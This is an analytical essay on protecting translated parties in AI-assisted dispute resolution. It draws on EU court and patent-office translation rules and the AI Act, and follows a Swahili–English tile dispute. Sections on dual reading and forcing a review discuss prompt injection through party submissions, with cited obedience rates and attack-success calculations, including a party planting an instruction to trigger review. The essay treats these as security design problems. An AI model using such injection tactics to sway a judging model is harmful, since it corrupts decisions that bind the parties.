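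The project used language models to draft joint statements, which human experts reviewed and the participants then voted on. At least 84% of the participants on every side supported each final statement. The vote let people reject wording that misrepresented them, whereas a party to an adjudication may be bound by a decision based on a translation they never approved.

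## Safeguards for a translated party

Courts and tribunals have rules about who pays for a translation, which text counts when two versions differ, and who must show that a translation is wrong. An operator can borrow from these rules, although most were written for cases where someone involved can read both languages.

### Who pays

In EU criminal proceedings, Directive 2010/64/EU gives suspects who don't understand the language of the case the right to a written translation of essential documents, such as charges and judgments. The state pays for it whatever the outcome of the case, and suspects can complain if the translation is poor.

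The directive mainly covers what suspects have to read, not what they write. James Brannan, writing for EULITA, the European association of legal interpreters and translators, describes the 2015 case of Mr Covaci, a Romanian who was charged in Germany with driving without insurance and forging an insurance document, and had two weeks to object to a fine. The EU Court of Justice held that Germany could require a written objection to be in German, even from someone who didn't speak it, though he could have objected orally through an interpreter. Brannan calls this a gap in the directive and thinks the case law of the European Court of Human Rights may be more generous.

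A service that followed the directive's model would translate the buyer's case and the decision for the seller in Mombasa, but leave the seller to pay for translating the Swahili statement.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Multilingualism Policy*, each case has a "language of the case", one of the EU's 24 official languages and usually that of the applicant or the national court involved. The parties plead in that language, and the Court's own translators put the pleadings into French, the pivot language in which the judges deliberate. The Court does the translating because its judges need it. The same reasoning suggests that an operator who chooses English for the judging model should pay for translation into English.

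The rules of procedure of the Court of Justice of the European Union, however, require a party to supply translations of supporting documents that aren't in the language of the case, though translated extracts of long documents are enough unless the Court asks for more. Arbitration rules also tend to make the party filing a document responsible for translating it. A seller with a long file of phone messages could reduce the cost by having only the relevant ones translated, as long as the full file remains available.

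### Which text prevails

The Court's judges normally draft judgments in French, but the version in the language of the case is authentic and prevails if the two differ. Pleadings in the language of the case are also authentic. A decision-maker can therefore work in a pivot language without giving it priority. An AI mediator could do the same by treating the seller's Swahili text as authoritative and the English translation as a working copy.

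The decision is harder, because the tile dispute has two languages and a case before the Court has only one. If the English settlement makes the seller pay for the broken tiles and the Swahili version makes the seller pay for the loss, the parties have agreed to different things. The service should say in advance which version is binding and have a human translator check the few lines that matter most, such as the sum, the deadline and the claims each side gives up.

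Giving priority to the original helps only if somebody notices that the translation differs from it. The Court employs lawyer-linguists, who have legal qualifications and know at least three EU languages, but an AI service may have nobody who can read a submission in Swahili.

The seller also needs a remedy if the difference is discovered late, and the American Arbitration Association's rules don't clearly provide one. A service could allow corrections to decisions that rely on a passage whose translation differs from the original in a way that matters. The buyer could also request a correction if the English translation left out an admission the seller made in Swahili.

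### Who must show that a translation is wrong

Examiners at the European Patent Office (EPO) often need to know what an older document in another language disclosed. Under the EPO's *Documents in a non-official language*, they may rely on a machine translation, even one with grammatical mistakes, if the content is still understandable. A party who objects must show what is wrong with that particular translation, for example by supplying a better one of the relevant parts, rather than just argue that machine translation is unreliable.

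The burden can shift when a translation is plainly unclear. *Patents In, Garbage Out?* (2014) quotes an appeal board that couldn't decide a case because the outcome depended on the amount of a chemical described in an earlier document, and the machine translation left that amount unclear. The board sent the case back for a decision based on a certified translation. D Young & Co's *Examination division need certified translation*, which seems to concern the same decision, calls it very unusual because the office itself had to obtain the translation.

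In another case, a party relied on a machine translation of a Japanese document, and the board found the translation barely understandable. The patent law blog Just Patent Law (2018) reports that the board thought the party should have filed a certified translation as early as possible, and that the board used the machine translation only to help it understand the drawings. The blog questions whether the office's rules allow a board to expect a certified translation that it hasn't asked for.

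These decisions deal with obviously bad translations. "The buyer signed and complained" is clear English, so under the EPO's rule the seller would have to prove the translation wrong, perhaps without being able to read it or pay for a better one.

Under a fairer rule for an AI service, the seller would only have to point to a passage and explain in Swahili what it means. The operator would then pay a human translator to check that passage. At the 10 cents a word assumed earlier, checking 60 words would cost $6, or the translator's minimum fee if that is higher. The operator might still need to limit the number of challenges, since a party could otherwise dispute every sentence.

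### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, meaning they are legal but must meet requirements on, for example, accuracy and human oversight. High-risk uses include helping a court interpret facts and law or apply the law to the facts, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration and mediation. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the rules for these uses apply from 2 December 2027. As of October 2026, most of the technical standards for complying with them were still being developed.

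The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limit the dispute-resolution category to procedures whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. A system that helps decide an arbitration would normally be high-risk, even if a human arbitrator signs the award, but one that helps a mediator guide the parties to a voluntary agreement would not.

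The boundary is hard to apply because EU law lets parties ask a court to make a mediated settlement enforceable. A settlement may therefore gain legal force after the AI has finished its work, but the provider has to classify the system before selling it. The draft leaves legal effects to be determined under national law, case by case.

It is also unclear how the Act treats the translator. *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition*, on ai-act-law.eu, lists the translation of initial documents among merely preparatory tasks, which can be exempt from the high-risk rules. But under the draft guidelines, several AI components that together materially influence a decision count as one system. If the judging model reads only the translator's English, the translator clearly influences the decision, so the exemption probably wouldn't apply.

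The Commission's example of court transcription supports that reading. Software that only turns speech into text is not high-risk, even though mistakes in a transcript may affect someone's rights. That classification could change if another AI system then picks out the key arguments from the transcript, which is close to what a judging model does with a translation.

Under the draft, the high-risk rules don't cover AI tools that the parties and their lawyers use themselves in court cases, and the same presumably goes for arbitration. The rules then wouldn't cover a translation app that the seller used before filing. An operator could therefore reduce its obligations by requiring everyone to file in English, which would leave the seller with less protection.

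In consumer disputes, 2025 amendments to the EU's rules require the service to tell the parties when it uses automated decision-making. Both sides can also have a human review the process, according to the law blog Conflict of Laws. A reviewer who reads only English would be little help to the seller, so an operator who wants this right to protect translated parties has to provide a reviewer who knows both languages.

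### Keeping the original and marking ambiguous terms

The first safeguard is to store the submission exactly as the party filed it and link each English sentence to its source. Anyone who later doubts a phrase can then quickly find the original wording. The service should also record which translation model and version produced the English, because the supplier may replace the model before anyone complains.

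The translator can also mark words with several meanings. For *dhamana*, a note might list "guarantee, warranty, security for a debt, or bail". The service should store these notes separately from the translated statement so that the judging model doesn't mistake them for the seller's words. Taking the meanings from a fixed glossary is safer than letting the translator write freely, because an injected instruction could influence a freely written note even if the translator is isolated from the rest of the file.

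Listing the possible meanings is also better than recommending one, since "security for a debt" and "warranty" could lead to different decisions. If the seller says which meaning applies, the service can compare the answer with the contract.

The translator adds a note only where it recognises a choice, so its confident mistakes will go unmarked. Notes could also make the seller's statement look less certain than the buyer's, which may be just as ambiguous but has no notes. If a periodic language-swap test showed that translated parties were losing cases because of the notes, the operator could resolve the ambiguities before the judging model reads the statement.

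### Asking the party to confirm

The seller can't check the English, but can check a Swahili text based on it. The obvious choice is a back-translation, where the service translates the English back into Swahili and asks the seller whether it matches what they wrote.

Back-translation can miss an error when a second mistake cancels the first. Swahili speakers count the hours from about sunrise, so *saa nne*, literally "hour four", means ten o'clock. A translator that takes it literally writes "four o'clock". If it makes the same mistake in reverse, it turns "four o'clock" back into *saa nne*, although the correct Swahili is *saa kumi*. The seller sees the original words and approves them, while the judging model receives a time that is six hours off.

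An error can also disappear when the back-translation is correct. If the translator wrongly renders *dhamana* as "bail", a correct back-translation gives *dhamana* again, which matches the original. Using a different system for the back-translation might avoid the mistake about the time, but not this one, because *dhamana* can mean both "bail" and what the party intended.

Let *e* be the chance that the English gets a fact wrong, *h* the chance that back-translation hides the mistake, and *r* the chance that a correct fact comes back looking wrong. If the seller approves everything that looks right,

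P(wrong, given that it looks right) = *eh* / (*eh* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*))

With made-up values of 5% for *e*, 60% for *h* and 10% for *r*, the result is 3.4%, so a fact that passes the check is only slightly safer than an unchecked one. On average, a statement with 40 facts would contain two errors, and the seller would see signs of 0.8 of them, miss the other 1.2 and get 3.8 false alarms.

A list of facts may work better. The service extracts the main claims from the English and shows them in Swahili as short items in a fixed format. The time appears as "16:00", which the seller will recognise as wrong. Instead of repeating *dhamana*, the service can ask the seller whether they promised to pay for tiles that broke on the way. For *pole kwa hasara*, it can ask whether they accept responsibility for the loss or are only expressing sympathy.

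The facts must come from the English version, because the judging model will read that version. A list taken from the Swahili could be accurate even if the English was wrong. Human translators can check the fixed wording once for each language, so each case needs new translation only for the names and details that fill the gaps.

A list can miss a sentence that the translator left out, so the seller needs to be able to add missing points. Some sellers will approve the list without reading it properly, especially if it is long. Others may try to improve their evidence by passing off a change of story as a translation error. The service should therefore show corrections to the buyer and check disputed ones against the original. Any free text the seller adds must go through the same translation and detection as the statement, or it becomes a new way to insert instructions.

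An operator can find out which method works better by planting known errors in translations and counting how many Swahili speakers notice with each.

The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator is a partial precedent. Its parties comment on the case summaries and, as Gorer describes, review a conflict-of-interest checklist proposed by the AI. Neither step involves confirming a translation, but the service already pauses for the parties to check the AI's work, and that pause could include a list of facts in the seller's language.

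### Dual reading and its security cost

Dual reading can catch errors that the seller misses, because it suggests that something went wrong if the originals and the translations lead to different results. The buyer's English is the same in both readings and is not translated into Swahili and back.

Reading the original can weaken security by reintroducing an injected instruction that translation and an English detector had removed. How much this matters depends on what the second reading can affect.

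Let *a* be the chance that an instruction succeeds through the translation and *b* the chance that it succeeds in the original. Suppose that 80% of instructions survive translation and the detector catches 90% of those. Llama 3 obeyed 99.2% of English instructions in the academic reviewing experiment, so *a* is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.992, or 7.9%. In the same experiment, *b* was 2.6% for Arabic after removing noise, and 88.0% for Chinese. The table assumes that success in one reading is independent of success in the other.

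| How the service uses the readings | Chance that the attack decides the case | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reads only the translation | *a* | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| The party wins if either reading favours it | 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) | 10.3% | 89.0% |
| A difference sends the case to a person | *ab* | 0.2% | 7.0% |

Deciding the case on the original text would remove nearly all the protection against instructions written in Chinese. Giving one model both texts carries a similar risk, because the model may obey an instruction in either one.

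In the last row, reading the original can only trigger a human review, so an attack has to succeed in both readings to decide the case unnoticed, assuming the reviewer would recognise it. This makes dual reading safer than translation alone, though only slightly for Chinese. The real benefit is probably smaller, because an instruction that works well in one reading is more likely to work in the other. Dual reading also adds almost no protection against an English instruction inside a Swahili submission, which reaches the judging model in both readings, so the original still needs its own detector.

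For this design to work, the direct reading must return only a result in a fixed format, such as a winner and a sum. Ordinary software then compares the two results. If the direct reading also produced written reasons and the service put them into the judging model's prompt, those reasons could contain an injected instruction.

Agreement doesn't prove the translation is right, because the model may misread the original in the same way. Verdicts also often differ for reasons unrelated to translation errors. If they changed as often as they did in Yin's experiment, 1,000 cases would produce 107 to 144 human reviews. Running each reading more than once would filter out some random differences before human review.

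### What a party gains by forcing a review

A party can cause a review on purpose, for instance by planting an instruction that works in only one of the readings. Whether that pays depends on what the review can change. Let *p* be the party's chance of winning without a review and *q* its chance with one, *V* the amount in dispute, *D* the value of the delay and *c* the party's cost. Then

expected gain = (*q* − *p*)*V* + *D* − *c*

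Suppose the seller faces a $2,000 claim and has a 30% chance of defeating it. If the reviewer decides the whole case afresh, that chance might rise to 40%, which is worth $200 to the seller. A month's delay is worth another $20 if the seller would otherwise have to borrow the money at 12% a year. If there is no fee, the seller gains $220 by forcing a review. A party that expects to win would have less reason to force one.

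A narrower review removes most of that incentive. If the reviewer just corrects the English and returns it to the judging model, the seller's chances improve only if the translation was wrong. A deadline of two working days leaves the seller little to gain from the delay. The service should also keep both provisional results secret, or a party could use a review to learn which way the case was going.

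Charging for every review would deter sellers with genuine translation errors, so the operator could charge only when the reviewer finds a deliberate attempt to manipulate the model. A company that files thousands of cases could still overwhelm the reviewers, so the operator could also monitor how often each party's submissions trigger a review.

The buyer can't trigger a review in the same way, because dual reading doesn't change the English statement. To keep the procedure even-handed, either side should be able to request a check of a particular passage. The buyer may have good reason to request one if a translated sentence seems to leave out something the seller admitted.

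### Review by someone who reads both languages

To limit automation bias, the reviewer should read the Swahili passage and write down what it means before looking at the English.

Having reviewers check everything is expensive, so the operator has to choose what they check. The judging model can list the passages its draft relies on, and the reviewer can start with those. Similarly, the board in the patent case wanted a certified translation because the outcome depended on one document. But the list won't include a sentence that the translator omitted, so the reviewer should also check some passages from the original at random. Randomly checking 10 of 40 facts gives a 25% chance of including any particular error.

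### The tile dispute from start to finish

Suppose the buyer in Leeds claims $2,000. Both sides agree that a forklift knocked over some crates in the buyer's yard at one in the afternoon, and that the buyer bears the risk of breakage after signing for the delivery. The seller writes *mnunuzi alisaini saa nne*, "the buyer signed at ten o'clock", and *ndugu yangu aliona vigae vikifungashwa*, "my relative saw the tiles being packed". The relative is a distant cousin who works for an independent packing company.

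The service stores the Swahili submission and translates it into English. In the English version, the buyer signs at four o'clock, after the accident, and the witness is described as "my brother". The glossary covers trade terms, so the translator adds a note about *dhamana* in the warranty clause but none about the time or the witness.

The seller then gets a list of facts in Swahili, notices "16:00" and changes it to "10:00". A back-translation would probably have shown *saa nne* and hidden the error. Because the change helps the seller, the service tells the buyer and marks the time as unconfirmed. The list describes the witness as *ndugu yako*, "your relative", which is true, so the seller approves that description.

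The judging model now decides the case twice. With the corrected English, it finds that the buyer bore the risk of the forklift accident. When it reads the Swahili directly, it wrongly takes *saa nne* to mean four o'clock and finds for the buyer. Without the seller's correction, both readings would have contained the same mistake, and the service would have seen no difference between the two decisions.

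Because of the difference, the passage about the signature goes to a reviewer who knows Swahili. The reviewer confirms that *saa nne* means ten o'clock, so the corrected translation stands and the direct reading has no further role. Nobody asks the reviewer about the sentence on the witness, which isn't in the random sample either.

The judging model accepts that the buyer signed before the accident, but finds that poor packing may have caused some of the damage. It gives the packing evidence little weight because it identifies the witness as the seller's brother, and proposes that the seller pay $500. The seller's Swahili copy of the explanation uses the word *ndugu* again, so the seller still has no reason to suspect a mistranslation. The seller can reject the proposal, but doesn't know that the witness's relationship needs correcting. A human translator, who would have charged $300 for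 all 3,000 words, might have asked what kind of relative the seller meant.
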